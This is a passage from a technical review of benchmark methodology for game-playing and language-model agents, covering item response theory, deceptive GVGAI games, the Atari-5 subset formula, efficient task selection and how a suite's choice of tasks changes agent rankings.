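- They can enter the number of wins out of five for each GVGAI level. Bulut does this for repeated attempts at computer-terminal tasks, though with a simpler model that gives every task the same IRT discrimination.
- *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) accepts fractions as well as passes and failures, so a win rate of 0.6 could go in directly.
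- For scores, *Training Reinforcement Learning Agents and Humans With Difficulty-Conditioned Generators* (2023) uses a continuous model of an agent's total reward, but it too estimates only a difficulty for each task.

A much simpler check needs no fitted curve. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) correlates models' results on each question with their total scores on the other questions, and treats a negative or near-zero correlation as a warning. With a few dozen agents, the same calculation on normalised game scores or ranks would show whether a game favours the stronger agents about as well as the two-parameter model does, without producing values of 58 or 123.

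The choice of model matters less for ranking the agents. Bulut found a correlation of 0.995 between abilities from the two-parameter model and those from the simpler one. In the Atari and GVGAI data, ranking by ability gave almost the same order as ranking by average normalised score.

### Generality

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo use difficulty, IRT discrimination and ability as three indicators and add a fourth, generality. An agent is general in their sense if it succeeds consistently on easy games and fails only on harder ones. They group the games by difficulty, calculate the variance of the agent's results within each group, and define:

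generality = 1 / (sum of the variances within the groups)

Suppose two agents each pass two games out of four. One passes both easy games and fails both hard ones. Its variance within each group is 0, so its generality is infinite. The other passes one easy game and one hard one. Its variance is 0.25 in each group, so its generality is 1/0.5 = 2. The variance over all four games is 0.25 for both agents, so it would not distinguish them.

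An agent that fails everything also has infinite generality, so generality means little without the agent's ability. Generality also depends on the difficulty estimates, so their weaknesses affect it. Each difficulty group on Atari contained only about ten games.

Generality had almost no correlation with ability, at −0.16 on Atari and −0.03 on GVGAI. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo conclude that progress on these suites did not come mainly from a loss of generality, but the samples are too small to be sure. With the 40 Atari agents, a true correlation of −0.4 could produce an estimate of −0.16, and the uncertainty is larger with the 23 GVGAI agents.

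The new indicator helps to interpret negative IRT discrimination. If every agent were perfectly general, every game would separate the agents at a sharp threshold and none would have negative discrimination. A negative value can therefore arise because strong agents have specialised and neglected some kind of game. Removing the game would hide this weakness, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo suggest that adding more games of the same kind may be better.

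### Games built to mislead agents

A game that weak agents win may be a bad test, or it may reveal something the other games miss. This is easier to judge when the game's designers set out to trick strong agents. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) wrote such games for GVGAI in *Deceptive Games*, including Invest and SisterSaviour. They tested 36 agents on 11 levels of seven games, ten times per level, and defined what an agent had to do on each level to show it had avoided the trap.

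They ranked the agents by the number of levels each had succeeded on at least once. The table shows the total number of successes on eight of the levels, and how many came from the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked agents.

| Level | What counted as success | All agents (of 360) | Top ten (of 100) | Bottom ten (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Pass up nearby coins for a path with more | 116 | 63 | 18 |
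| Flower | Let a flower grow before picking it | 133 | 64 | 14 |
| Invest | Give up points now for more later | 124 | 34 | 21 |
| WaferThinMints 1 | Eat nine mints and avoid the fatal tenth | 235 | 100 | 23 |
| WaferThinMints 2 | The same, then leave by an exit that wins the game | 48 | 43 | 1 |
| SisterSaviour | Rescue three hostages, then beat the enemy | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Take the dangerous route to the better exit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
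| Butterflies | Let the butterflies multiply before catching them all | 158 | 24 | 49 |

Most of the deceptive levels still favour the higher-ranked agents, although each level helped to determine the ranking. Only Butterflies clearly favours the lower-ranked ones. The agent wins by catching every butterfly, at 2 points each, but butterflies that reach a cocoon release more butterflies. An efficient agent catches them quickly and wins with a low score, but a play counted as a success only if the agent won with more than 30 points. IceLab, ranked first, succeeded twice in ten plays, while Greedy Search, ranked 33rd, succeeded nine times.

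The two-parameter model would describe this pattern poorly, because its curve can only rise or only fall as ability increases. The 16 agents in the middle of the ranking succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as the bottom ten and more than twice as often as the top ten. The three lowest-ranked agents succeeded only once in 30 plays. Agents seem to need some competence to succeed at Butterflies, but too much makes them succeed less often.

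Butterflies reveals a weakness in the strongest agents, which take an early win and forgo the points, but the weaker agents were not necessarily being patient. In *"Superstition" in the Network* (2019), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues trained a learning agent on Flower, where a flower's value grows from 0 to 10 points if left alone. The agent's score rose as it learned where the flowers were, then fell as it got faster at collecting them, because the flowers no longer had time to grow. Bontrager and colleagues suspect that the planners that scored higher hadn't understood the game either and were just slow to collect the flowers.

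The results of Anderson and colleagues allow a rough test of whether success on Butterflies reflects patience. Ten agents succeeded there at least seven times out of ten. If patience explained their success, they should also do well on Flower and Invest, which reward waiting. They did worse than the other 26 agents on both games, averaging 3.3 successes out of ten against 3.8 on Flower, and 1.7 against 4.1 on Invest. These agents show no sign of a general ability to wait, so Butterflies is a poor test of patience.

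SisterSaviour is a better candidate for a game that tests an ability ordinary games miss. Only four of the 36 agents ever succeeded at it, and one of them ranked 34th, so those results alone could be a fluke. In Anderson's later experiments, the ensemble agents that won SisterSaviour also had the three highest win rates across the deceptive games and won a wider range of games than the other agents, as one would expect if they had an ability the others lacked.

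## Small sets of games that predict the full suite's result

Stephenson and colleagues used information gain to choose ten GVGAI games that nearly identify which agent is playing, but they didn't consider how well that agent does on all 108 games. A researcher who can't run a full suite usually wants to estimate a new agent's aggregate score on it. Identifying agents and estimating their aggregate scores can require different games. In the invented table, Shooter separates agent C from A and B by a huge margin, but its order (C, A, B) differs from the order on the suite's median (A, C, B). Duel has much smaller gaps but ranks the agents exactly as the median does.

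### Five Atari games in place of 57

In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter looked for a small predictive set of games because few research groups could afford to run all 57. They estimated that repeating one run of Agent57 on the full suite would take 21,375 GPU hours and cost between $30,673 and $110,352 at the cloud prices of the time.

They collected published scores for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had results on at least 40 games. The target was each algorithm's median normalised score over the suite. Normalised scores differ between games by orders of magnitude, so the researchers took logarithms:

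transformed score = log₁₀(1 + max(0, normalised score))

A score no better than random play becomes 0, a score of 100% becomes 2.00, and DQN's 1,327% on Breakout becomes 3.12. On this scale, going from 100% to 200% counts about as much as going from 1,000% to 2,000%, so games with very high scores don't dominate the fit.

Linear regression then finds the weight for each game that brings the weighted sum of transformed scores closest to the transformed median. The researchers left out the usual constant term so that an agent playing at random would get an estimate of 0. They tried every set of five from the 56 eligible games, about 3.8 million sets, which took an hour on a 12-core computer. (Surround was ineligible because too few algorithms had scores on it.) They judged each set by ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the algorithms into ten groups and predicts each group with weights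 fitted to the other nine. The winning set gives this formula, where each name stands for the transformed score on that game:

log₁₀(1 + estimated median) = 0.382 × Battle Zone + 0.311 × Name This Game + 0.124 × Phoenix + 0.081 × Q\*bert + 0.068 × Double Dunk

Doubling an agent's normalised score raises the estimated median by about 30% on Battle Zone but only 5% on Double Dunk. An agent that scores 100% on all five games gets an estimated median of 85%, because the weights add up to slightly less than 1.

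The table compares sets of different sizes, with R² calculated on the transformed medians.

| Set | Games | R² | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Atari-3 | Name This Game, Battle Zone, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | The same three, Double Dunk, Q\*bert | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | The same five, Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master, River Raid | 0.992 | 7.2% |
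| Early DQN paper | Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest, Space Invaders | 0.756 | 38.9% |

The seven games of the early DQN paper predict the median less well than Name This Game does alone. Single games range from an R² of 0.002 for Surround to 0.903 for Zaxxon. Pong, Tennis and Surround predict badly, probably because most algorithms reach their low maximum scores, and exploration games predict badly because most algorithms score near the minimum. Zaxxon is the best single predictor but isn't in Atari-5, because the search selects games that predict well in combination. It isn't Atari-1 either, because the researchers drew the smaller sets from Atari-5 so that anyone who starts with one game can add the others later.

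A small set of games can predict the full suite's result because many Atari games give similar results. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze chases with nearly the same rules, have the most similar scores of any pair. Skiing is an exception, and its scores have a correlation of −0.55 with Frostbite's. It awards the whole score at the end, and agents easily learn to race downhill and ignore the penalties for missed flags.

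Aitchison and colleagues also fitted a formula for each of the 57 games. These formulas explain 71.5% of the variance in the transformed scores with the Atari-5 games as inputs, and 80.0% with the Atari-10 games. Both figures include the input games, which predict themselves perfectly. If every game counts equally, the figure for the 52 games outside Atari-5 is about 69%. Some of the formulas are implausible. The one for Montezuma's Revenge gives Battle Zone a weight of 1.26 and Name This Game a weight of −1.16, so improving only at Name This Game would lower an agent's predicted score on Montezuma's Revenge.

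### Which orderings a subset can preserve

Negative weights are a more serious problem in a formula used to rank agents. *Atari-5* contains two short proofs about negative weights in cases where one agent is strictly better than another, meaning that it scores at least as high on every game and higher on at least one.

The first proof shows that no score based on only part of a suite can always rank a strictly better agent higher. Two agents might differ only on a game outside the subset. Their scores on the subset would then be identical, so any formula using only those scores would give them the same result. In the invented table, a version of agent A that could explore Cavern would be strictly better than A, but the two would tie on a subset without Cavern.

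The second proof shows that a weighted sum with no negative weights never ranks a strictly better agent lower. If agent a scores at least as high as agent b on every game, its transformed scores are also at least as high, because the transformation never reverses the order of two scores. Multiplying by nonnegative weights and adding up the games preserves the inequality. The argument fails if a weight is negative. Suppose a regression gave Skiing a negative weight because scores on it tend to fall as scores on other games rise. An agent that improved only at Skiing would then move down the ranking. More flexible formulas, such as neural networks, can cause the same reversal. All five Atari-5 weights are positive, so the published formula cannot cause it.

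The guarantee applies only when one agent is strictly better than the other. Agent A in the invented table is strictly better than B, so no set of games with non-negative weights can rank it below B. But A beats C on two games and loses to it on Shooter, so the proofs don't apply to that pair. Most close contests between strong agents are like this, and whether a small set of games ranks them correctly depends on how accurate its estimate is. Among the fitted algorithms, the DQN successors IQN and Rainbow have medians of 237% and 227%. An error of 10% is enough to reverse this 4% gap, and Atari-5 does reverse it, with estimates of 215% for IQN and 225% for Rainbow.

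### Testing the formula on new agents

Aitchison and colleagues tested the formula on a later paper, the first they found at a 2022 conference that had results for the five games and at least 40 games overall. It compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Actual median | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 147% | 118% |
| C2D | 133% | 111% |
| IQN | 129% | 95% |
| C51 | 109% | 96% |

The estimates were 18.9% too low on average, nearly twice the error in the fitted data, but most of the error was common to all four algorithms. When the researchers divided every result by Rainbow's, the average error for the other three fell to 6.7%. The estimates reversed the order of IQN and C51, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.67 for the four algorithms. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the paper's main result would have held, since its new algorithm, C2D, still came second. They recommend comparing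 Atari-5 estimates only with each other, never with actual medians.

They also tried Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places it has found and explores from there. Its developers had allowed 400,000 frames per game, against 108,000 for the algorithms used to fit the formula, and this limit affects how high an agent can score. The formula predicted a median score of 1,620%, about 12% above the actual 1,446%. This is a good result for such an unusual agent, but it doesn't test whether the formula detects skill at exploration, because the median depends little on the few exploration games.

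The cross-validation was less demanding than these two tests. The data contain three entries for DQN, two for MuZero and many DQN variants, so an algorithm in the held-out group was usually similar to some of those used for fitting. The researchers also used the cross-validated errors to choose the best set, and the lowest of 3.8 million estimated errors is probably somewhat too low. When an algorithm had no score for a game in a set, they left it out of that set's fit, so different sets were evaluated on slightly different groups of algorithms. These weaknesses are not enough to explain an R² of 0.984, but an error nearer 20% than 10% would not be surprising for a new kind of agent. A language model that plays through tools would differ more from the fitted data than anything the researchers tried.

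If the Atari-57 median doesn't reflect exploration, a small set of games chosen to predict it won't either, even if the prediction is perfect. The median also depends on which games make up the full suite. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) reports a median of 127.5% for its agent on 56 games and notes that using the older set of 49 games changes the figure by 21 points. The medians in the Atari-5 data are each based on 45 to 57 games.

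Researchers still use Atari-5, though not always with its formula. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests an agent on the five games with five training runs each. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that its method beats the baseline on Phoenix and Q\*bert and matches it on the other three. Phoenix and Q\*bert have small weights in the formula, so even doubling both scores would raise the estimated median by only about 15%. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) replaces Double Dunk with four other games because it could not train a good expert player for Double Dunk. The five-game formula can't be used with that set, but the three-game formula can because it doesn't include Double Dunk.

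The method also works on other suites. *ARLBench* (2024) used it to choose test environments for programs that tune the settings of learning algorithms. For one algorithm, SAC, results on four environments had a correlation of 0.94 with results on all eight. Halving the number of environments is a much smaller reduction than going from 57 games to five.

### Choosing tasks for language-model agents

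In 2026, several groups tested similar ideas on benchmarks for language-model agents, which use tasks instead of games. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, studied eight benchmarks of programming, web browsing, customer service and similar work. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, had the most agents, with 101. The other seven had between 13 and 38 each.

Ndzomga's rule keeps only the tasks that past agents solved in 30% to 70% of their attempts. At either end of that range, a result still carries 84% of the maximum Fisher information. The rule cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. Ndzomga compared the remaining tasks with sets of the same size chosen by other methods. A greedy method repeatedly added the task that most improved a regression's prediction of the full score, a random method drew 100 different sets, and a stratified method sampled evenly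 across levels of difficulty. Each selection used only the results of agents outside the test group, which avoids the bias in the Atari-5 search.

The table gives the Spearman correlation between the agents' rankings on the chosen tasks and on the full benchmark. The last column leaves out SciCode, which had only four tasks of medium difficulty.

| Selection | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Online Mind2Web | Average of seven |
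|---|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty | 0.980 | 0.921 | 0.94 |
| Easiest | 0.970 | 0.913 | 0.92 |
| Random (average draw) | 0.980 | 0.808 | 0.88 |
| Stratified | 0.979 | 0.798 | 0.88 |
| Greedy | 0.988 | 0.612 | 0.86 |

Greedy selection was the best method on Terminal-Bench, which had 101 agents, and the worst on Online Mind2Web, which had 22, apparently because it fitted chance patterns in the smaller set of results. Selecting the hardest tasks did worst overall, with a correlation of 0.64 across the benchmarks, because nearly every agent failed them. Selecting the easiest tasks did well mainly because many of them were of medium difficulty. On benchmarks with few easy tasks, this method chooses almost the same set as selecting medium-difficulty tasks.

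On Terminal-Bench, random sets of tasks did about as well as medium-difficulty ones, and even the worst random set had a correlation of 0.962. On Online Mind2Web, the worst random set fell to 0.543, so Ndzomga considers random selection too unreliable to use. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets the worst of many random sets against an average for the medium-difficulty rule, but the rule also has the higher average on most benchmarks. Overlap inflates all the correlations, because the chosen tasks make up a third to a half of most of the benchmarks they are meant to predict.

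Predicted rankings stayed more accurate than predicted scores when the agents changed. Ndzomga predicted the results of agents that ran on a scaffold (the software around the model) absent from the data used to choose the tasks. With the best method for each benchmark, the R² for scores fell from 0.90, when the test left out one agent at a time, to 0.65 with the new scaffold. The Spearman correlation for rankings fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Similarly, the estimates in the Atari-5 case study were all too low but mostly in the right order.

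A filter on pass rates can't detect a task that favours weaker agents. The deceptive game Butterflies, for example, has a success rate of 44% and would easily pass the filter, but correlating its results with scores on the other games would reveal the problem. The filter also needs updating as agents improve and tasks of medium difficulty become easy. Ndzomga suggests running the full benchmark occasionally and selecting new tasks if the rank correlation drops below 0.75.

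### Estimating a score from a handful of tasks

In *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, Johnson and Helm (2026) tried to predict full scores from far fewer tasks. They used 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. For each system under test, they removed every past system built on the same family of models. They then chose tasks at random or adaptively. The adaptive method gave the system whichever task had the highest expected Fisher information at the current estimate of its ability.

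They also used the traces, which record what a system did during each task. A language model summarised each trace, and a second program compared the summaries with those of past systems to find systems that had worked in a similar way. The table gives the mean error on SWE-bench Verified in percentage points.

| Estimate based on | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on random tasks | 44.2 | 17.5 | 8.2 |
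| IRT, random tasks | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| IRT, adaptive tasks | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| IRT and traces, random tasks | 8.1 | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| IRT and traces, adaptive tasks | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.4 |

Predicting a new system's score as the average of past systems' scores, without running the new one, gives an error of 13.9 points. Using its pass rate on five random tasks gives a larger error. Item response theory (IRT) does better because it considers which tasks the system passed. With five tasks, adaptive selection cuts the IRT error by about 30% on both benchmarks, and traces help most when only one or two tasks are used.

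Adaptive selection makes the plain pass rate misleading. On Terminal-Bench, the pass rate's error rose from 12.4 points after five adaptive tasks to 13.2 after twenty, probably because the method keeps choosing tasks that match each system's ability, so strong and weak systems both pass about half of them.

Johnson and Helm also checked how often each method picked the better of two systems whose full scores were at least 5 points apart. With one random task per system on SWE-bench Verified, the pass rate picked correctly for 69% of pairs, IRT for 79%, and IRT with traces for 88%. With five tasks per system, all three picked correctly more than 90% of the time. Even the pass rate on a few random tasks can therefore rank clearly different systems, although it estimates their scores poorly.

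### How well random subsets do

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, explain why random subsets usually work but sometimes fail badly. Agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If a random subset happens to be too easy, nearly every agent's score on it is too high. For a large pool of agents, this common shift has a standard deviation of about:

common shift = σ × √((N − k) / (k × (N − 1))) × √r

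Here k is the number of tasks chosen from N, σ is the standard deviation of one agent's results across tasks, and r is the average correlation between two agents' results. If a subset has 20 of 100 tasks, each agent passes half the tasks, and r is 0.3, the standard deviation is 10 points for each agent's estimated score and 5.5 points for the shift common to all agents. Testing more agents doesn't reduce this shift, but it cancels out when two agents are compared on the same subset. This helps explain why subsets predict rankings better than scores.

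Ling and colleagues tested random subsets on 70 benchmarks, ten of them for agents. On those ten, a random fifth of the tasks gave a mean error of 3.65 points. Two methods that group tasks by past results, TinyBenchmarks and ZipBench, had errors of 3.80 and 3.90. Ling and colleagues' own method, BestRand, had an error of 3.14. It runs five past models on a larger random pool of tasks and draws 128 random subsets from that pool. It then keeps the subset on which the models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool.

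The methods that learn from past results had only five past models to work with, a severe handicap. With hundreds or thousands, the best of these methods performed about as well as BestRand. Their weakness with unfamiliar models may matter more. When the researchers chose tasks using older models and tested newer ones, random subsets had a mean error of 2.01 points, while the learning-based methods had errors of 2.15 or more.

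Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, find that regression works better when there is more data and the new models resemble the old ones. They choose questions whose results have high mutual information with the full score and low mutual information with the questions already chosen. On pass-or-fail benchmarks for language models, this method beat random selection and several other methods when there were 30 or 50 past models, but it did poorly with very few. The estimates were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest, so they advise against using the method on models far outside the range of those used to fit it. An agent that beats every earlier one is such a case, so its developers should run the full suite.

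A new suite has no past results to guide the choice of games. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) chose whole datasets by their content, such as the statistical properties of the data, and measured how well each choice preserved the ranking of models. For 112 time-series datasets, repeatedly adding the dataset least like those already chosen gave an average Spearman correlation of about 0.95 over subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with 0.92 for random subsets. For 30 datasets used to test recommender systems, the same method and random choice both averaged about 0.82. Choosing by content helps only if datasets with similar content also rank the models similarly, and a designer can't check that without running some agents.

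## How the choice of games changes the ranking of agents

A small set of games can nearly reproduce the full suite's ranking, but somebody also chose the games in the full suite, and a different choice can put a different agent first. Suppose agents P and Q play three games, and the organiser then adds an exact copy of the second game.

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Mean of three | Mean with the copy |
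|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.567 | 0.525 |
| Agent Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.533 | 0.550 |

P leads on the original three games and Q leads on the four, although neither agent has changed. The copy simply doubles the weight of game 2. If the games have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, P is ahead when:

0.4 × w₁ > 0.2 × w₂ + 0.1 × w₃

With equal weights of 1, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.3. If only w₂ grows, P loses its lead once w₂ passes 1.5.

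Real suites rarely contain exact copies, but many contain tasks with a lot in common. In a suite of 19 image tasks discussed in *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021), two tasks use the same computer-generated pictures. Those pictures count twice in the average, even though models that do well on one of the two tasks tend to rank lower on the suite as a whole.

A large score range also has the same effect as a large weight, as in the earlier examples of Maze and Video Pinball. If game 3 gave five times as many points, P's total would be 3.3 and Q's 3.6, so Q would lead even without a copied game.

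Adding a game on which every agent gets the same score can't change their ranking by mean score, because it adds the same amount to every total, but it can change their ranking by median score. Q has a higher median than P on the three original games, 0.5 against 0.4. After the organiser adds two easy games on which both agents score 1, P's median is 0.9 and Q's is 0.6.

The organiser can also choose the games after seeing the results. Three games allow seven different selections, counting single games, and P leads on four of them and Q on three. A researcher who prefers Q can put it ahead by leaving out game 1, and still report only correct numbers. Stephenson and colleagues say that many participants in large benchmark challenges pick the problems on which their own algorithm does well. They expect this to continue as long as testing on every problem costs too much, and they don't want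 reviewers to reject good papers for lack of computing power. The cost is an obstacle for many groups. When *Atari-5* appeared in 2022, a public website listed 17 algorithms with results on all 57 Atari games, and only one came from a group outside Google or DeepMind.

### Different winners in GVGAI

In 2018, Stephenson and colleagues used their table of 27 agents and 108 games to ask whether different agents did well on different kinds of game. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of game results on which the agents differ most, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, on which they differ most, and so on. (Programs usually calculate these sums with a singular value decomposition of the score table.)

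The first ten components accounted for 80.1% of the variance. The agent MaastCTS2 ranked first on four of them, and six other agents ranked first on one each. Twenty of the 27 agents made the top five on at least one component. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that if an organiser chose games aligned with one component, the top agent on that component would almost certainly win the competition.

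That goes a little further than the analysis. A component can give some games negative weights, so an agent may rank first on it partly by doing badly at those games, which no competition rewards. Still, seven different agents lead the ten components, which is a lot for a pool of 27.

A smaller set of GVGAI results allows a direct check. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues tested six agents on four games in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents* (2016), and each agent played each game 500 times. Four of the agents had won past contests, and the other two, OLMCTS and RHGA, came with the software as samples. Under the competition's points system, OLETS won with 68 points and YBCRIBER came second with 66.

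Using the published points, leaving out one game at a time produces three different winners. OLETS still wins if Aliens or Seaquest is left out, but YBCRIBER wins if Butterflies is. Without Sheriff, YBCRIBER and Return42 tie on 51 points, and Return42 wins the tie-break because it came first on a game and YBCRIBER never did.

Part of this instability comes from awarding points by rank. On Sheriff, OLMCTS won 97.4% of its plays, OLETS 97.2% and YBCRIBER 96.8%. These differences are not statistically significant, but the agents received 25, 18 and 15 points respectively. Three more wins in 500 plays of Sheriff would have made YBCRIBER the overall winner.

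Pérez-Liébana and colleagues then altered the games in five ways. One version deducted a point for every action. In another, the simulator the agents use for planning reduced future scores by 10% for each step ahead. The other three replaced a quarter of the actions with random ones, in the game only, in the simulator only, or in both. The last column shows how many pairs of agents changed order, out of the 14 pairs whose totals differed on the unaltered games.

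| Version | OLETS | YBCRIBER | Return42 | YOLOBOT | OLMCTS | RHGA | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 68 | 66 | 59 | 57 | 57 | 45 | |
| Actions cost points | 61 | 80 | 49 | 58 | 57 | 47 | 3 |
| Future scores reduced | 78 | 43 | 44 | 56 | 73 | 58 | 8 |
| Random actions in both | 50 | 53 | 63 | 51 | 83 | 52 | 9 |
| Random actions in game | 55 | 58 | 49 | 56 | 85 | 49 | 6 |
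| Random actions in simulator | 63 | 60 | 49 | 58 | 71 | 51 | 5 |

With random actions in both the game and the simulator, OLETS fell from first place to last. Its average win rate dropped from 89% to 50%, while OLMCTS's dropped only from 82% to 75%. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues note that agents with simple position evaluations coped better with noise, and that Return42 and YOLOBOT, which search for an exact sequence of moves, seemed to handle unexpected noise badly.

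They nevertheless describe the GVGAI challenge as "fairly robust", pointing out that OLMCTS beat RHGA in every version, but the other 14 pairs of agents each changed order at least once. Their other conclusion, that altered versions of existing games can add information about the agents, has better support. An organiser can therefore extend a suite without designing new games.

### Single Atari games against the median

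Dehghani and colleagues measured how closely the ranking of seven methods on each of 46 Atari games matched their ranking by median normalised score over all 46. They used published results for methods of offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recordings of play instead of by playing the game itself.

Kendall's tau between the ranking of seven methods on a single Atari game and their ranking by median score over all the games averaged about 0.49. A typical game therefore reversed about five of the 21 pairs of methods. On nine control tasks, tau between the single-task ranking and the ranking by mean score averaged about 0.54. The mean and the median over the Atari games also ranked the methods differently. Dehghani and colleagues note that a few games with very high scores, such as Atlantis, dominate the mean.

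A single game is the smallest possible suite, so these numbers overstate the risk for anyone who tests on ten or twenty games. But rankings can also differ between larger suites. Dehghani and colleagues ranked more than 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from a pool of eight language tasks. The 70 sets produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

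### Random subsets of 57 control datasets

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, September 2026) is the most thorough test of composition so far. It covers 162,864 policies, trained with ten offline learning algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. Half of the datasets came from Atari games and half from continuous-control tasks, in which a program sets quantities such as the force on a robot's joint. The experiment with random subsets used only the 57 control datasets, so its percentages apply to simulated robots and mazes, not games.

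Omi and colleagues scaled the scores so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the average result in the recordings, which they call expert performance. They planned 200 combinations of settings for most pairings of algorithm and dataset, and averaged the best quarter of the results. They summarised each algorithm with two aggregate scores, the optimality gap and the interquartile mean. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from expert performance, with results above that level counted as no shortfall. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores.

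For example, on the eight datasets of PointMaze, in which a ball moves through a maze, the algorithm BCQ scored 0.020, 0.054, 0.151, 0.156, 0.252, 0.576, 0.664 and 0.770. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, is 0.28, while the ordinary mean is 0.33.

Whether BCQ or ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, ranks higher on the full suite depends on how the scores are aggregated. The ordinary mean of the published scores puts BCQ ahead, 0.94 to 0.93. That mean includes one pendulum-balancing dataset on which BCQ scored 11.13 and ACT scored 1.50. Without that dataset, ACT leads by 0.92 to 0.76. Omi and colleagues treat ACT as the winner on the full suite because it ranks first among the ten algorithms on both of the aggregates they used.

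The study drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes and counted how often another algorithm ranked first on both aggregates. The figure for 25 datasets is approximate and comes from a separate curve.

| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

These percentages are on the low side for two reasons. Subsets on which the two aggregates gave different winners didn't count, even though ACT failed to win them outright. Each subset is also part of the suite it is compared with, so a subset of 20 contains more than a third of the datasets used to rank ACT first. A fresh sample of 20 similar tasks would probably produce a different winner more often.

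Even an honest researcher who picks ten datasets at random therefore has about a one-in-four chance of naming the wrong winner. With five independent random subsets of ten, the chance that at least one gives the wrong winner rises to about 76%, although that winner might not be the algorithm the researcher was hoping for.

Omi and colleagues also searched their 8,000 subsets for ones that favoured particular algorithms. They found a subset of 12 datasets that put ACT first, one of 10 that put DT (Decision Transformer) first and one of 12 that put BCQ first, each by a clear margin on both aggregates. Of the three, only ACT also ranks first on the full suite. The paper that introduced DT used 12 control datasets, so a subset selected to favour one algorithm can be as large as a published evaluation.

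The reversals come from large differences between groups of tasks. ACT leads on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, and on a set of kitchen tasks. BCQ leads on PointMaze, and DT leads on tasks for a robot hand. A subset with many PointMaze datasets therefore tends to favour BCQ.

The largest group, with 28 of the 57 datasets, contributes much less. It covers standard tasks such as walking and balancing, where most of the algorithms match the recordings. Seven of the ten algorithms have interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, with margins of error of about 0.03 to 0.05. IQL has the highest interquartile mean in this group and ACT has the smallest optimality gap, but these leads are too small to mean much. The differences are larger on the four medium and large ant mazes, where ACT scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and DT stays below 0.5.

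### Where the recordings came from

Omi and colleagues also grouped the control datasets by the source of the recordings: people, scripted programs, trained policies, imitations of those, or a trained policy guided by a planner. Kendall's tau between pairs of groups averaged 0.17 on the interquartile mean and 0.16 on the optimality gap, compared with about 0.26 for random groups of the same sizes. They conclude that rankings transfer poorly from one source of recordings to another.

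However, a dataset's source is hard to separate from its task. All eight scripted datasets use PointMaze, all six planner-guided ones use AntMaze, and 28 of the 32 from trained policies use the walking and balancing tasks. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from comparing different tasks.

The robot-hand datasets allow a cleaner comparison because they include the same tasks with different recordings. On the door-opening task, DT scores 1.23 and ACT 0.06 after learning from recordings that include an imitating policy. After learning from people, ACT scores 0.52 and DT 0.04. The source of the recordings can therefore reverse a ranking, but one task isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

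### A separate ranking on Atari

Five of the algorithms also learned from Atari recordings, with 100,000 steps of play per game. Omi and colleagues dropped five games whose recordings contained almost no reward, which left 52.

| Algorithm | Interquartile mean | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| BCP | 0.986 | 0.184 |
| BC | 0.953 | 0.200 |
| CQL | 0.911 | 0.230 |
| DT | 0.840 | 0.249 |
| BCQ | 0.052 | 0.825 |

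BC (behaviour cloning) imitates the recorded actions, and BCP imitates only the better recordings. BCQ, which led on PointMaze, hardly beats random play on Atari, while CQL rises from last place on the control tasks to third on Atari. To rule out a programming error, Omi and colleagues ran CQL's original code on the control datasets it could be tuned for, and it did no better than their own version.

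The order of the top three agents is uncertain because the margins of error on their interquartile means, about 0.09 to 0.12, are larger than the gaps between them. In the published scores, BCP beats BC on 24 games, loses to it on 20 and ties on eight, so BC would beat BCP on every game in a suite made up of those 20. BCQ has the highest score only on Private Eye, but that score is 5.7 with a margin of error of 3.9.

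### Seeds and tuning

A ranking can also change when the games stay the same. One cause is the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. Training the same algorithm again with a new seed shows how much of the result was due to chance. Another is tuning, the search for settings such as the learning rate.

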